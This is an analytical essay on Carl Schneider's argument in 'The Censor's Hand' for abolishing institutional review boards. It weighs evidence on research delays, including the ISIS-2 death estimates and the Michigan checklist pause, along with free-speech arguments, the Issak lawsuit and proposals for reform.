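# Carl Schneider's "The Censor's Hand" and the case against ethics-board review of AI research

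## What ethics boards do and why Schneider would abolish them

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee, usually at a university or hospital, that must approve research on people before it starts. Most countries have such ethics boards. In the United States, federal rules require them for federally funded research, and universities have extended the requirement to nearly all research their staff and students do on people, from drug trials to interviews about political opinions. Carl Schneider (1948–2023), who taught law and internal medicine at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that this system inevitably does more harm than good and that the government should abandon it. A later book by the physician Simon Whitney, *From Oversight to Overkill*, calls for repairing the system rather than abolishing it. Commentators have since applied the general case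 against ethics boards to the debate over whether boards should approve AI research in advance.

### From protocol to approval

The boards grew out of scandals. For forty years from 1932, the US Public Health Service followed untreated syphilis in hundreds of Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. It told the men they were getting free treatment and withheld penicillin once it became available. Newspapers exposed the study in 1972, and two years later Congress passed the National Research Act, which wrote review boards into law. Also on people's minds was a 1963 case at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn, where researchers injected live cancer cells into poor elderly patients without their consent, over the objections of three physicians they consulted.

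The 1974 act also created a commission, whose Belmont Report (1979) sets out the three principles that boards apply. Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires weighing risks against benefits, and justice requires choosing subjects fairly. The Common Rule, a regulation that many federal departments share, turns these principles into a procedure. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, oversees the boards and can suspend a university's federally funded research on people.

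Each institution runs its own ethics review because legislators did not want a central bureaucracy, according to *Regulating creativity* (Bledsoe, Sherin and colleagues, 2007). A board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution, according to *Regulation of Research on Human Subjects* (American Association of University Professors (AAUP), 2013). A university that wants federal money must assure the government that its other research on people meets the same moral standards. It could design a separate procedure for that work, but most universities send everything through the board because they worry about lawsuits and their grants.

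A study begins with a protocol, in which the researcher describes whom she will recruit, what she will do to them or ask them, what could go wrong and how she will store the data. She sends it to the board's office with the consent form, the recruitment flyer and often a full list of interview questions. Staff sort projects by risk. Some are exempt, those with minimal risk can go to one or two experienced members, and the riskiest need a meeting of the board. Members ask whether the researcher has kept the risks down, whether the likely benefits justify them, whether she is choosing subjects fairly and whether the consent form tells people what they need to know. They may approve the study, reject it or send it back for changes, and nobody else at the university may approve a study they have rejected.

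Russell Warne, a former psychology professor writing for the James G. Martin Center, notes that after a board approves a study, the researcher must return to the board before changing anything, even the wording of a flyer, and must report unexpected problems and (at most universities) when the study ends.

The government's revision of the Common Rule took effect in January 2019. The new version no longer counts oral history, journalism, biography or historical scholarship as research if the work is about the particular people it discusses. It exempts surveys and interviews with adults if the answers are anonymous or if disclosing them could do no serious damage. A new exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions", which are brief, harmless tasks such as solving puzzles. Most low-risk studies no longer need yearly re-approval. So the rules that Schneider attacked in 2015 were somewhat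 stricter than today's. But universities commonly have the board or its staff decide whether a project is exempt, and scholarly associations were already complaining about that arrangement when the AAUP surveyed them.

### Permission for every study

As a lawyer, Schneider asked about this system what he would ask about any regulation, namely what problem it addresses and whether it can do more good than harm. He thought hardly anyone had asked this. Social Science Space (2012) reported on a panel where he spoke alongside Cleo Caldwell, a psychologist and board member. In the reporter's unfriendly summary, Caldwell considered ethical regulation so self-evidently good that nobody needed to justify it.

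Schneider calls the boards' method event licensing, which means requiring permission for each separate act, here each study, before it happens. He describes it as "gruesomely inefficient", a phrase quoted in *Research Censorship on Campus* (2015), a review of the book by the health-law professor George Annas. The reasoning is that a licensing scheme spends effort on every application but can prevent harm only in the few studies that would have hurt someone. Whether that effort is worthwhile depends on how much harm those studies would do and how often a board can identify them from a written protocol. If most studies carry only everyday risks, nearly all the effort goes into delaying and rewriting harmless work.

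Schneider concluded from the literature that most studies carry only everyday risks. "Research is not especially dangerous," he wrote, in a passage that his friend and colleague Nicholas Bagley quotes in *Should IRBs be dismantled?*, a post for The Incidental Economist. Schneider argued that much biomedical research involves no physical contact with patients, that most contact cannot cause serious injury, and that sick people are if anything safer inside a study than outside one. He thought the risks of social science were "trivial compared with daily risks like going online or on a date."

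One problem with this evidence is that much of it comes from research that boards had already screened. Schneider assumed that researchers generally design studies to minimize risk. *The Function of—and Need for—Institutional Review Boards*, a review in Pacific Standard, replied that they may do so because of the boards. This is a fair point about clinical trials, since a safety record compiled under review cannot show how trials would go without it. The point is much weaker for interviews and surveys, because journalists and pollsters ask people the same sorts of questions every day without a board and with no obvious pattern of injuries.

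The AAUP made a similar distinction based on where the risk comes from. A drug trial can hurt people through what the researcher does to them, while a questionnaire can hurt them mostly through what happens to their answers afterwards. The association saw no reason to think that board members are good judges of data storage. It recommended a plain exemption for research on autonomous adults that consists only of surveys, interviews or watching behavior in public. It also pointed out that most laws list what they forbid and permit everything else, whereas the American Common Rule requires approval for any research it doesn't list as exempt. By the AAUP's account, Germany and the Netherlands required ethics review only for clinical trials.

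All of that would reduce event licensing without ending it. Schneider wanted to end it because he did not think "human-subject research" was one kind of activity with one set of dangers. He thought regulators should identify the specific threats research poses and then choose a tool for each.

### How boards decide

Schneider spent four of his six chapters arguing that ethics boards judge badly. If they judged well, even an inefficient licensing system might be worth having. In a 2015 interview with Inside Higher Ed, he called the system "virtually a model of how to regulate badly". In practice, he said, boards answer to nobody and "may intervene as they wish". They have "little more than empty principles" where other regulators have rules. They can ignore due process and need not explain themselves. Their members cannot be competent in all the specialties they regulate, and the boards regulate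 more details of more research than they can responsibly review.

The empty principles come from the Belmont Report, which Schneider called a "Sacred Text" that people invoke more than they read. He said it leaves boards with "a kindergarten ethics". Annas, who quotes these lines and disagrees with much else in the book, thought OHRP would have done better to ignore the report when it redrafted its rules. The report offers no ranking or test for respect, beneficence and justice, so a board member who dislikes a questionnaire can nearly always find a principle to cite against it.

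Schneider's favorite example concerned vitamin A for newborns in intensive care. One board refused to allow a trial because giving the supplement seemed too dangerous, and another refused the same trial because withholding it did. Schneider pointed out in a 2018 lecture that any doctor on those wards was free to give the vitamin or not, and even to keep records, and needed permission only to compare the two groups of babies. The boards disagreed about a medical fact that the trial was meant to settle, so the case is better evidence that they lacked expertise than that their ethics were incoherent, which is how it is usually told. Pacific Standard's reviewer defended the inconsistency in general, arguing that rules for so varied a field have to be broad and that "one man's incoherence is another man's flexibility". That flexibility seems to have little use here, since newborns do not differ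 much from one hospital to the next.

In places Schneider overstated how lawless the boards are. The Common Rule requires a board that rejects a study to give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. It also limits boards' jurisdiction, since they should disregard the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. But the duty to give reasons covers only rejections, not demands for changes, and a researcher who refuses the changes gets no approval, so the duty doesn't apply to most of a board's power. The rule also doesn't require an appeals process, though every scholarly association in the AAUP's sample that mentioned appeals wanted one.

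Schneider thought that even a board of decent people would drift towards restriction, because refusing a study is safer for the board than approving one. If a board says no, he told Inside Higher Ed, "little harm can come to them", since the researcher may be dismayed but will need the board's permission again and can't risk alienating it. If a board approves a study that causes trouble, the university may face embarrassment, lawsuits and federal sanctions, whether or not the board was at fault. A bad refusal may also harm patients who would have had a better treatment, but unlike the victims of a bad approval, they can't be identified and don't know they were harmed. Schneider put the toll of this drift at thousands of lives a year. He thought it worst where boards feel most protective, and on the External Medicine Podcast in 2022 he argued that special protections for vulnerable groups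 hurt those groups by blocking research that might produce treatments for them.

Pacific Standard's reviewer observed that a board's successes are invisible as well, since no one can say much about disasters that did not happen. This is true, and it is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know that boards prevent nothing. But boards still have an incentive to be too cautious, and getting no credit for their successes gives them even less to weigh against the fear of blame. A better reply would be that boards also have a reason to approve studies, because their universities depend on research grants, and that they rarely refuse studies outright. If Schneider is right that boards are too cautious, this must show up mostly in delays, demanded changes and studies that researchers never bother to propose, which are much harder to count than refusals.

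### Licensing speech

The charge of censorship in the book's title comes from the law professor Philip Hamburger. His *The New Censorship* (2004) compares IRBs to the Star Chamber, the English court that in the seventeenth century required people to get a licensor's permission before printing a book or pamphlet. He argues that the First Amendment was written to forbid that practice, and that government may license conduct and products, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses drugs, but not speech. Yet a professor needs a board's permission even if he "merely wants to ask individuals about their political opinions".

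The usual reply had been that nobody has a right to federal money, so the government may attach conditions to it. Hamburger answered that reviewing proposals to decide what to fund differs from using the money to make universities set up a licensing system for research across the country. Much of the research that passes through that system has no federal funding.

Schneider fully agreed with the charge that institutional review boards (IRBs) censor research, telling Inside Higher Ed that "IRBs have become censors because they have been told to censor." The boards are allowed to decide what researchers ask and how they ask it, analyze the answers and report them. In ideologically controversial fields, he thought board members would be tempted to promote their own preferences.

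A reviewer in Pacific Standard wrote that "IRB scrutiny is not censorship" and that the point needed no complex argument, though it probably needed some. The reviewer's one specific complaint was that Schneider borrowed a line about the First Amendment from *Watchtower v. Stratton*, a case about Jehovah's Witnesses preaching door to door, without making the origin clear. The complaint about the missing reference is fair, but the case is more relevant than the reviewer suggested. The Supreme Court struck down a village's requirement that people get a permit before knocking on doors to talk to residents. That requirement licensed speech, and making an interviewer get a permit before talking to strangers is fairly similar. But the case doesn't establish that university research counts as everyday public discourse, which is the setting the Court had in mind.

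Annas, who wants boards reformed rather than abolished, agreed with Schneider that surveys and interviews of adults should need no review, but he doubted the constitutional argument for this. The First Amendment restrains government, and Annas found it difficult to see a committee of non-government workers appointed by their own institution as a government agency, even at a public university. He was more persuaded by the argument that universities should never impose prior restraints on speech, as a matter of academic freedom. That argument applies equally to private and public universities, but a professor usually cannot enforce it in court and has to persuade the university. Some are trying to do so. Honeycutt and Weiss, in *How institutional review boards threaten groundbreaking research in higher ed*, describe guidance from the Academic Freedom Alliance that treats the boards as a threat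 to the freedom to do research.

A court may soon rule on the constitutional argument. Idil Issak, an anthropology student at the University of Tennessee, wanted to interview Ethiopian domestic workers in the United Arab Emirates for her doctorate. According to her lawsuit, the university's board repeatedly demanded revisions, including a narrower scope and letters vouching for the study's "cultural appropriateness", as The College Fix reported in *Student sues after U. Tennessee rejects research due to ‘cultural appropriateness’* (2026). Hamburger's organization, the New Civil Liberties Alliance (NCLA), brought the case in June 2025. He said in a statement issued with NCLA's *Issak v. University of Tennessee Complaint* (2025) that IRBs "revive the licensing of words". The trial is set for May 2027, more than three years after Issak first submitted her proposal.

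The university's lawyers argue in their *Reply in Support of Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that the review requirement is aimed at "the risks and purpose of a contemplated research project", not at speech, and that Issak wants to act in the university's name without letting it look at her plans. Her side has since gained a precedent in *Chiles v. Salazar*, where the Supreme Court held eight to one that Colorado's ban on conversion therapy regulated speech rather than conduct. If a therapist's conversation with a client is speech, an anthropologist's conversation with a domestic worker presumably is too. But the precedent does little to rebut the university's claim that it may supervise work done under its name. That claim is close to Annas's reason for doubting that boards are government regulators.

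Even if Issak won completely, the boards would still be in charge of drug trials, because the free-speech argument applies only to research that consists of talking. For all other research, Schneider has to rely on his argument that the boards are inefficient and use bad judgment.

### Punishment instead of permission

When Inside Higher Ed asked what should protect subjects instead of ethics boards, Schneider pointed to doctors and journalists. Doctors must treat patients every day with unproved methods, and their misjudgments, he said, kill and injure far more people each year than research has in all its modern history. Journalists invade privacy and damage reputations in ways that researchers would find wholly unethical. Yet the law punishes wrongdoers in both professions afterwards, and no board approves each treatment or interview question beforehand, because, in his view, everyone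 can see that such a board would do more harm than good.

Researchers already face the same after-the-fact sanctions. Injured subjects can sue them, and researchers can lose their standing, funding and jobs, according to the passage from the book that Bagley quotes in The Incidental Economist. Funders also often review a project's ethics beforehand. Schneider said that if all this is not enough, legislators can add more sanctions or harsher ones.

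The comparison works better for journalists than for doctors. Doctors need a license to practice, and new drugs need FDA approval before they go on sale, so medicine requires plenty of prior permission, though not for each treatment. That supports Schneider against event licensing in particular, but it gives him no example of a dangerous profession that the law controls by punishment alone. Doctors also have a duty to act for their patients, while a researcher wants to find something out and may have reasons to keep a subject in a trial that the subject would do better to leave.

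Pacific Standard's reviewer objected above all that a lawsuit "comes much too late anyway". The review describes Dan Markingson, a 26-year-old with a psychotic illness who was pressed into a trial of antipsychotic drugs though he could not meaningfully consent. Staff ignored concerns about his worsening condition, and he killed himself in 2004, so damages could not have helped him.

Schneider can answer that the threat of a lawsuit makes researchers careful beforehand, and that a board's approval of the trial in which Markingson died did not save him. (The reviewer drew the opposite lesson, that the case shows the need for more and better review.) Both answers have some force, but deterrence only works if injured people find out what happened to them and can win in court. The men at Tuskegee went decades without knowing what the doctors were doing, and when Markingson's mother sued, a Minnesota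 court held that the university was immune. Legislators could remove such immunities, and Schneider's offer of harsher sanctions presumably includes this, but a government that abolished the boards first would take away one protection before the other was in place. Waiting to act until someone has been harmed looks most reasonable where the harm is small, traceable and possible to compensate, which is more often true of interviews than of new drug trials.

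Heavier liability also might not get rid of the boards. Pacific Standard's reviewer notes that institutions can use them as a defense against negligence claims, since a hospital with a board can say that it took reasonable precautions. The AAUP cites fear of lawsuits as one reason universities send research through review when no federal rule requires it. Higher damages would give hospitals more reason to keep a committee. But hospitals could then choose which studies to send to it, and one that sent only the dangerous studies would no longer require a license for every study.

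## Do ethics boards cost more lives than they save?

Schneider's claim that the boards do more harm than good depends on the size of each, and he devoted a chapter of *The Censor's Hand* to the costs. He told Inside Higher Ed that dealing with IRBs can take 15 percent of the budget of a study run at several sites. Because he said "can" and the figure comes from researchers' accounts of their own experience, it is safer to read it as a bad case than as an average. The system also wasted the most on studies at several sites, because each hospital's board reviewed the same protocol. Later reforms allowed one board to supervise a study across institutions, according to City Journal's review of Whitney's book, so the share may be lower now.

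Those parallel reviews at least revealed how much boards disagree. An Australian survey suggests that the opposite rulings two boards gave on vitamin A for newborns were not an isolated case. Christie, Gabriel and Dear, in *Adverse effects of a multicentre system for ethics approval*, questioned all 15 centres in one cancer trial about their dealings with their ethics committees. An application took 12 hours on average, and a final reply took 70 days. The replies varied widely, and only 40 percent seemed constructive.

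Researchers whose studies are under review are not neutral judges of what is constructive. The ethicist David Hunter points out in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* (2015) that when committees disagree, the strict one may have spotted a real risk. If it did, the lenient committees left their own patients exposed to that risk. Some of the committees made a mistake whether or not the strict one was right.

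### The heart-attack trial

The argument that ethics boards cause more deaths than they prevent rests mostly on ISIS-2, a 1980s trial that tested aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase as treatments for heart attacks. It enrolled 17,187 patients at 417 hospitals. *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) reports that 8.0 percent of the patients who got both drugs died of heart or circulatory causes within five weeks, compared with 13.2 percent of those who got neither.

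British doctors could recruit a heart attack patient by mentioning that he would be taking part in research, while American doctors needed him to sign a 1,750-word form during the heart attack. Britain recruited about 6,000 patients and the United States about 400. Three of the British researchers, Collins, Doll and Peto, later argued that the American consent rules had delayed the results and caused at least a few thousand unnecessary deaths worldwide.

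In 2011 Whitney and Schneider turned this argument into a formula, which they published in the *Journal of Internal Medicine*. It multiplies four numbers:

- **Patients.** American hospitals admitted 760,000 people with heart attacks in 1987, and about 31 percent of such patients were eligible for the treatment. That makes 19,633 a month.
- **Fall in the death rate.** They used 5.6 percentage points.
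- **Delay.** The United States recruited 12 patients a month and Britain 177. If the Americans had matched the British number, the trial would have filled up eight months sooner.
- **Uptake.** Fewer than 1 percent of American cardiologists used such drugs for heart attacks before the trial, and by 1998 about 76 percent of eligible patients got them, a rise of 75 points.

The product is 6,538 American lives (multiplying the rounded inputs gives slightly more). The formula holds however gradually doctors change their habits. If a late result delays the whole rise in use by eight months, the number of patients who miss out equals eight months' worth of the eventual increase.

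The death rates in the trial's own report give a slightly smaller number, because 13.2 minus 8.0 is 5.2. Whitney and Schneider seem to have taken 42 percent off the 13.2 percent death rate. But 42 percent was the fall in the odds of dying, meaning deaths divided by survivors, and the fall in the risk of dying was nearer 40 percent. This is a small slip. The other assumptions matter much more, as the formula shows when they change:

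| Assumptions | American deaths |
|---|---|
| Whitney and Schneider's published figures | 6,538 |
| Same, with the trial's own 5.2-point fall | about 6,100 |
| 5.2 points, six-month delay | about 4,600 |
| 5.2 points, 20-month delay | about 15,300 |
| Aspirin's effect alone (2.4 points), eight-month delay | about 2,800 |

Collins cautiously estimated the delay at six months. Whitney and Schneider get twenty months by assuming that Americans would have enrolled as many patients per capita as the British did. They admitted that they could not prove how much of the delay the consent rules caused, and American cardiologists may have had other reasons to hold back. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who reviewed Whitney's book in 2023, wrote that a six-month delay caused about 6,000 deaths. That figure assumes that every eligible patient would have received the treatment. City Journal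 gives a range of 3,600 to 10,000 deaths, and the formula produces the lower figure if every input is set to its lowest plausible value.

The aspirin row matters because doctors already had evidence for streptokinase before ISIS-2 ended. GISSI, an earlier large trial, had provided what the ISIS-2 group called "strong evidence" that the drug reduced deaths. In January 1987, while ISIS-2 was still recruiting, its data monitoring committee also reported a clear benefit for patients treated within four hours. If some cardiologists would have adopted streptokinase on that evidence, the delay to ISIS-2 caused fewer deaths than the formula implies. Aspirin was the newer finding, since only the group's own pilot study had tested daily aspirin during a heart attack. Counting aspirin alone probably makes the toll too low, though, because many patients who could not take streptokinase could take aspirin.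 A toll in the low thousands seems reasonable if the consent rules caused the delay.

### Whether consent counts as a cost

Hunter objected that much of this delay had little to do with regulation. Researchers owe patients an honest request for consent whether or not a committee insists on it, so even without the boards, ethical researchers would have taken time to ask. This is a good objection to the formula, which counts all the American delay as waste. But it's hard to believe that researchers owed patients in the middle of a heart attack 1,750 words, and Hunter allows that one could call the American requirements too stringent. With a short, honest explanation, American researchers might have recruited patients nearly as fast as the British did. It's less clear that abolishing the boards would have led to such an explanation, since a hospital that fears lawsuits has its own reasons to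 want patients to sign a long list of risks.

Hunter also argued that researchers work on other projects while a committee deliberates, so the total amount of research, and the number of lives it saves, stays about the same. This is a fair objection to simply adding up waiting times across medicine, but it doesn't apply to ISIS-2, which was already running and recruiting patients slowly. And most of the centres that Christie and colleagues surveyed said that ethics applications took enough effort to limit how many other trials they could join.

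A later trial, SUPPORT, had similar trouble with consent. It compared ways of giving breathing support and oxygen to infants born at 24 to 27 weeks. All 18 boards that reviewed it required the parents' consent, although doctors routinely gave the same treatments without special consent. Whitney's editorial *The Python's Embrace* (2012) put the cost of obtaining consent at $200,000. Recruitment took 48 months, but would have taken 18 if three quarters of the eligible infants who did not take part had joined. The infants who did not take part were more likely to die than those who did, and their mothers were less likely to be white or to have insurance. The consent requirement therefore made the results less applicable to Black infants, whose death rate in the United States was double that of white infants.

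Still, SUPPORT is an awkward example for critics of consent. According to City Journal, the trial found that infants on higher oxygen died less often, so random assignment affected which infants lived. Nobody knew that beforehand, and an infant outside the trial might also have got the lower level. But a parent could reasonably want to know that chance would decide their child's oxygen level.

### The checklist study

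Peter Pronovost, a doctor at Johns Hopkins University, worked with more than 100 intensive care units in Michigan on a checklist for preventing catheter infections, which included washing hands and removing catheters patients no longer needed. O'Reilly (2008) reported for American Medical News that the infection rate fell by 66 percent. In the usual account, which Alexander repeats, OHRP then shut the study down and patients died while it was stopped.

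The units collected their data between March 2004 and September 2005, and the team published its results in 2006. In July 2007, after a complaint, OHRP (2007) ruled that Johns Hopkins had been wrong to treat the project as exempt. The office counted both patients and staff as research subjects, and said that Johns Hopkins had failed to ensure proper board review and consent. Johns Hopkins then told Pronovost to suspend the project until its board approved it, which OHRP (2007) acknowledged in a second letter that November. Pronovost confirmed that work with the data had stopped. OHRP did not tell hospitals in either letter to stop using the checklist.

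OHRP (2008) closed the case in February. It said hospitals were by then using the checklist purely to treat patients, so they needed no approval, and the rules "should not have inhibited this activity." It added that such a study would probably have qualified for a quick review and a waiver of consent. But Johns Hopkins had suspended the project because the same office had found it in breach of the rules.

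If the Michigan units kept using the checklist, any deaths from the pause happened elsewhere, in hospitals that would otherwise have adopted it sooner. The number of deaths depends on how well the checklist works. *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (Pronovost, Goeschel and Colantuoni, 2010) found that infection rates in Michigan were still lower 18 months on, but there was no comparison group. *Matching Michigan* (Bion, Richardson and Hibbert, 2013) reported on a similar program in 223 English units, and infections had also fallen in the hospitals that served as controls, probably because rates were falling everywhere. So nobody can say confidently how many people the pause killed. Whitney was careful in 2012, citing the philosopher Tom Beauchamp's view that the delay might have caused deaths if it had continued.

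The burden on other projects at Johns Hopkins is better documented. Johns Hopkins began checking its other federally funded projects to improve care. If any had wrongly skipped review, it planned to tell their leaders that they needed review and could not apply for an exemption. So a doctor could change how a ward worked, but needed a board's permission to collect data on whether the change helped. This supports Schneider's complaint about licensing each study. It is weaker evidence about how boards judge studies, because the Johns Hopkins board had let the project go ahead and the federal office above it objected.

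### Ten thousand deaths a year, or a hundred thousand

Alexander's review gives the largest estimate in this debate. He guessed, with "low confidence", that delays from ethics review kill between 10,000 and 100,000 Americans a year. He didn't show a calculation, but just before the estimate he mentioned ISIS-2, an Australian figure of 60 deaths a year, and COVID vaccine trials that never took place.

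The Australian figure, from Christie and colleagues, is the only yearly one. Whitney and Schneider explain that about 36,000 Australians died of cancer each year, and survival was improving by about 1 percent a year, or 360 lives. Ethics review took about two months, a sixth of a year, so the delay was estimated to lose a sixth of those lives, or 60. This figure extrapolates from one trial to every cancer patient in the country, although Alexander makes it sound like a count by presenting it as the number of people who died from delays in Australian cancer trials. It also assumes that research accounts for all of the improvement and that Australian committees delay all of that research, though much of it presumably happens abroad.

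Even on those generous assumptions, the number is far too small. The United States has roughly 13 times as many people as Australia, so 60 deaths there would correspond to about 800 in the United States. Cancer causes about a fifth of American deaths, so if death rates from all other causes were falling as quickly, and boards delayed that progress by two months too, the total would be about 4,000 deaths a year, or 2,000 for each month of delay.

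Reaching 10,000 would take a five-month delay. That is possible, since new drugs go through three phases of trials and, as Whitney and Schneider point out, boards delay each phase. Reaching 100,000 would require delaying all medical progress by more than four years. Even the 20-month wait in Scott, Chalmers and colleagues' *The ethics approval took 20 months on a trial* (2020), which led the researchers to return their funding, was less than half as long.

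The upper end of Alexander's range can therefore be right only if a great deal of research never happened, and calculations based on delays can't capture that loss. Whitney and Schneider say regulation has prevented important kinds of research in emergency medicine. Alexander suggests human challenge trials, which would have deliberately exposed volunteers to COVID to test vaccines faster. He thinks blocking them probably killed tens of thousands of people. But a pandemic doesn't come every year, and he said in a follow-up post that it was the government that turned the volunteers away. ISIS-2 can't account for the remaining deaths either. Whitney and Schneider called the trial unusual because it is rare to find a treatment that greatly reduces deaths from such a common disease.

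Elsewhere in the same review, Alexander summarizes Whitney as arguing that the stricter system since the 1990s prevents a single-digit number of deaths per decade and causes tens of thousands. If both numbers are per decade, that comes to a few thousand deaths a year, which fits the arithmetic much better. It is still a guess, but it doesn't depend on years of delay or a large body of lost research.

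### What the boards prevent

Whitney and Schneider did not claim to have done a cost-benefit analysis, and they said a full one would have to count the lives that regulation saves. Almost nobody has tried to count them. Whitney, replying to readers of Alexander's review, wrote that there is no national database of rejected proposals. He knew of no board that tries to track the abusive proposals it rejects, or that lets outsiders check whether its suggestions improved a study.

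The number of people whom research harms is also uncertain. Hunter, who defends review, quotes a 2004 complaint by Emanuel and colleagues that no one can say how many studies are under way, how many people take part or how many die because of them. He concedes that the evidence of benefit is weak. The best he can offer is a study of the letters that ethics committees send to applicants, which lets a reader infer what harms the committees headed off. Most were fairly minor, and they count as benefits only if the committees were right. Other writers have put it more harshly. Whitney quotes the law professor David Hyman's statement that "there is no empirical evidence that IRBs have any benefit whatsoever", and adds that if Hyman and other critics are right, the logical response is to abolish the boards. (Whitney's later book asks only for reform.)

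In that book, according to Alexander, Whitney could find five people who died unexpectedly because of research in the past 25 years. This number, which critics like, counts deaths that happened despite the boards, so it doesn't show how many would have happened without them. It also leaves out any death that nobody noticed or connected to a study. Whitney found no real evidence that such deaths were more common before 1998, when federal officials began punishing universities and the boards became much stricter. This suggests that the extra strictness added little safety. But there were boards before 1998 too, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen with no boards.

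The five deaths help show how many deaths the boards would have to prevent to make up for their delays. Suppose delays cause 800 American deaths a year, the low figure from the Australian method. Suppose also that Whitney missed 99 of every 100 research deaths, so the true number was 500 in 25 years, or 20 a year. To prevent as many deaths as they cause, the boards would have to stop 40 research deaths for every one they fail to prevent. That is possible, but it is a lot to assume without evidence. Defenders of the boards have a stronger case when they dispute the 800 figure, or when they point to benefits other than saving lives, such as protecting people's right to know that they are in an experiment. Boards might even speed up research if they make patients more willing to volunteer, though that too needs evidence.

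Individual disasters don't settle the question either. Both sides cite Dan Markingson's death in an approved trial. A committee that reads a protocol in advance can't see staff pressing a patient to join or ignoring warnings as he gets worse, but someone checking on patients during the trial might have seen both. The case therefore supports closer supervision of trials while they run, but gives little reason to think stricter approval beforehand would have saved him.

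More recent work has mostly added opinions and cases. Scott and colleagues surveyed people's views of ethics review, not its effects on patients. In *Science Is the Thing*, Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025) conclude that the costs to science now "far outweigh the benefits", but they argue from episodes chosen to illustrate the point, including some of their own. In one, Morris wanted to be a subject in his own brain-imaging study while his students watched. The board asked how he would obtain consent from himself, and approved the study after the semester had ended. Such stories are easy to collect because researchers remember them. But a medical researcher who commented on Alexander's review said they sent a project to a board every month or so and had never had one rejected or substantially changed.

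Researchers should be able to get better evidence. The 2019 revision of the Common Rule exempted many surveys and harmless experiments from review, so they could check whether complaints and injuries rose in those studies afterwards. Universities could also randomly assign low-risk proposals to a single reviewer or a full board, then compare the delays and what happened to the subjects. A similar experiment on dangerous drug trials would probably need a board's approval and would be much harder to justify, because that is where boards have the most harm to prevent.

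## Abolish or reform: replies from bioethics and progress studies

Annas called Schneider's case for abolishing the boards "simultaneously over-the-top and compelling". He worried that people would dismiss the book as a screed, and he urged ethics boards to make their members read it and discuss it at a meeting. But he wanted to reform the boards, partly because of continuing disputes over emergency research without consent and research on extremely premature babies and people with mental disabilities. Many of these subjects cannot consent for themselves, so Schneider's comparison with journalists interviewing adults is little help.

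Annas would take OHRP out of the health department, make it an independent agency and let it decide cases as well as write rules. It would review the most extreme studies itself and hear appeals from local boards. It would have to write opinions, which would gradually build a body of precedent. Local boards would meet in public, and most of their members would come from the public. Annas reasoned that a researcher who can't explain a study to those members has no hope of explaining it to her subjects. He would also cut consent forms to a page or replace them with a video of the consent conversation.

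Precedent would help with Schneider's complaint that boards have principles but no rules, since a board considering vitamin A for newborns could look up how an earlier case was decided. But Annas would give more power to OHRP, the office that found Johns Hopkins in breach over the checklist study. Alexander's review of Whitney on Astral Codex Ten describes a similar case from 2002, when OHRP halted a trial of how much fluid to give patients on ventilators. A panel of scientists unanimously praised the research, but the trial stayed closed for about a year. If a national appeals body made a mistake like this, it would impose it on every hospital.

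In *The Misregulation of Research?*, a review for the *Hastings Center Report*, the bioethicist David Resnik (2015) called Schneider's thesis "radical" and expected few readers to feel neutral about it. According to Resnik, Schneider thought that reforms such as the revision of the Common Rule, then still a proposal, would probably be "short-lived and ineffective". The revision has now been in force for almost eight years, so Schneider was wrong to expect it to be short-lived. Its effectiveness is harder to judge, because universities can keep reviewing studies that the government has exempted.

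The reviewer in Pacific Standard was much harsher, partly about Schneider's use of sources. The reviewer found some of the book's 1,084 references wrong or missing. For example, Schneider credited a quotation about the gene-therapy trial that killed Jesse Gelsinger to the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu, but it came from a 2004 paper by Richard Saver. The quotation also seemed to the reviewer to mean the opposite of what Schneider thought. Mistakes like these are serious in a book that relies so heavily on other people's findings, but they don't affect the main examples, and the reviewer retold the vitamin A story without disputing it.

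Some bioethicists conceded much of Schneider's criticism without joining his call to abolish the boards. Robert Klitzman, who interviewed board members for his own book, told IRB Advisor that one major problem was that review had "gotten in the way of science without providing any more protection for people". He added that nobody has complete data on whether boards deter unethical research.

### The book that progress writers read

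Progress studies is a loose movement of writers and institutes that study what speeds or slows scientific and economic progress. Its writers had obvious reasons to like Schneider's argument, but they mostly got it from other people.

Willy Chertman's 2022 article for the Center for the Study of Partisanship and Ideology (CSPI) argued that boards often "do more harm than good", which is Schneider's verdict almost word for word. Chertman wanted Congress to act because efforts to have federal agencies streamline the boards had achieved little. More sweepingly, he proposed removing social science from the boards' authority and leaving them the high-risk research. A 2022 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Institutional Review Boards Should be Curtailed*, called the article "a good piece" and reprinted long passages. Those passages rely on the historian Zachary Schrag, who had lobbied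 over the Common Rule revision and whose book *Ethical Imperialism* argues that the rules were never designed for social science.

Alexander's review appeared the following year, and Jason Crawford, the founder of Roots of Progress, soon used it as the starting point for his essay *Who regulates the regulators?* (2023). Neither piece mentions Schneider. So the argument reached progress studies from Whitney's milder book, though Schneider had some indirect influence through the heart-attack calculation he and Whitney published together.

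Whitney was also harder to dismiss as an outsider, since he had served on Stanford's ethics board for two years and thought he did good work there. His book is full of stories about ethics boards, including one that wanted volunteers in a study of skin bacteria to be warned about smallpox, which no longer exists outside laboratories. Alexander added his own story, about trying to record how often a bipolar disorder questionnaire already used on his psychiatric ward agreed with the doctors' diagnoses. The board reviewing his study insisted that patients sign consent forms in pen, but the ward allowed them only pencils. After the board demanded 27 changes, he and his colleagues gave up.

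Whitney wants to return to the pre-1998 system. He would allow spoken or minimal written consent for research without risk, and drop trivial warnings from consent forms. Universities would run their boards with less federal interference, and researchers could appeal to a dean or chancellor. Alexander doubted that any dean would overrule a board that had called a study unethical. Whitney's plan also conflicts with Annas's, because Whitney thinks federal pressure spoiled the boards, whereas Annas blames universities' own risk management and would strengthen the federal office.

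Whitney's book asked for reform, but it led Crawford further, to a position close to Schneider's. Crawford concluded that "the review-and-approval model is broken", meaning any system in which an authority must approve an activity before it goes ahead. His criticism is broader than Schneider's complaint about event licensing because it also covers a single approval that lets a company sell a drug for decades.

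### Were the boards ever good?

Schneider told Inside Higher Ed that the ethics-board system was "fundamentally misconceived". But if Whitney is right that it worked tolerably from 1974 to 1998, requiring approval before research begins can't be inherently unworkable.

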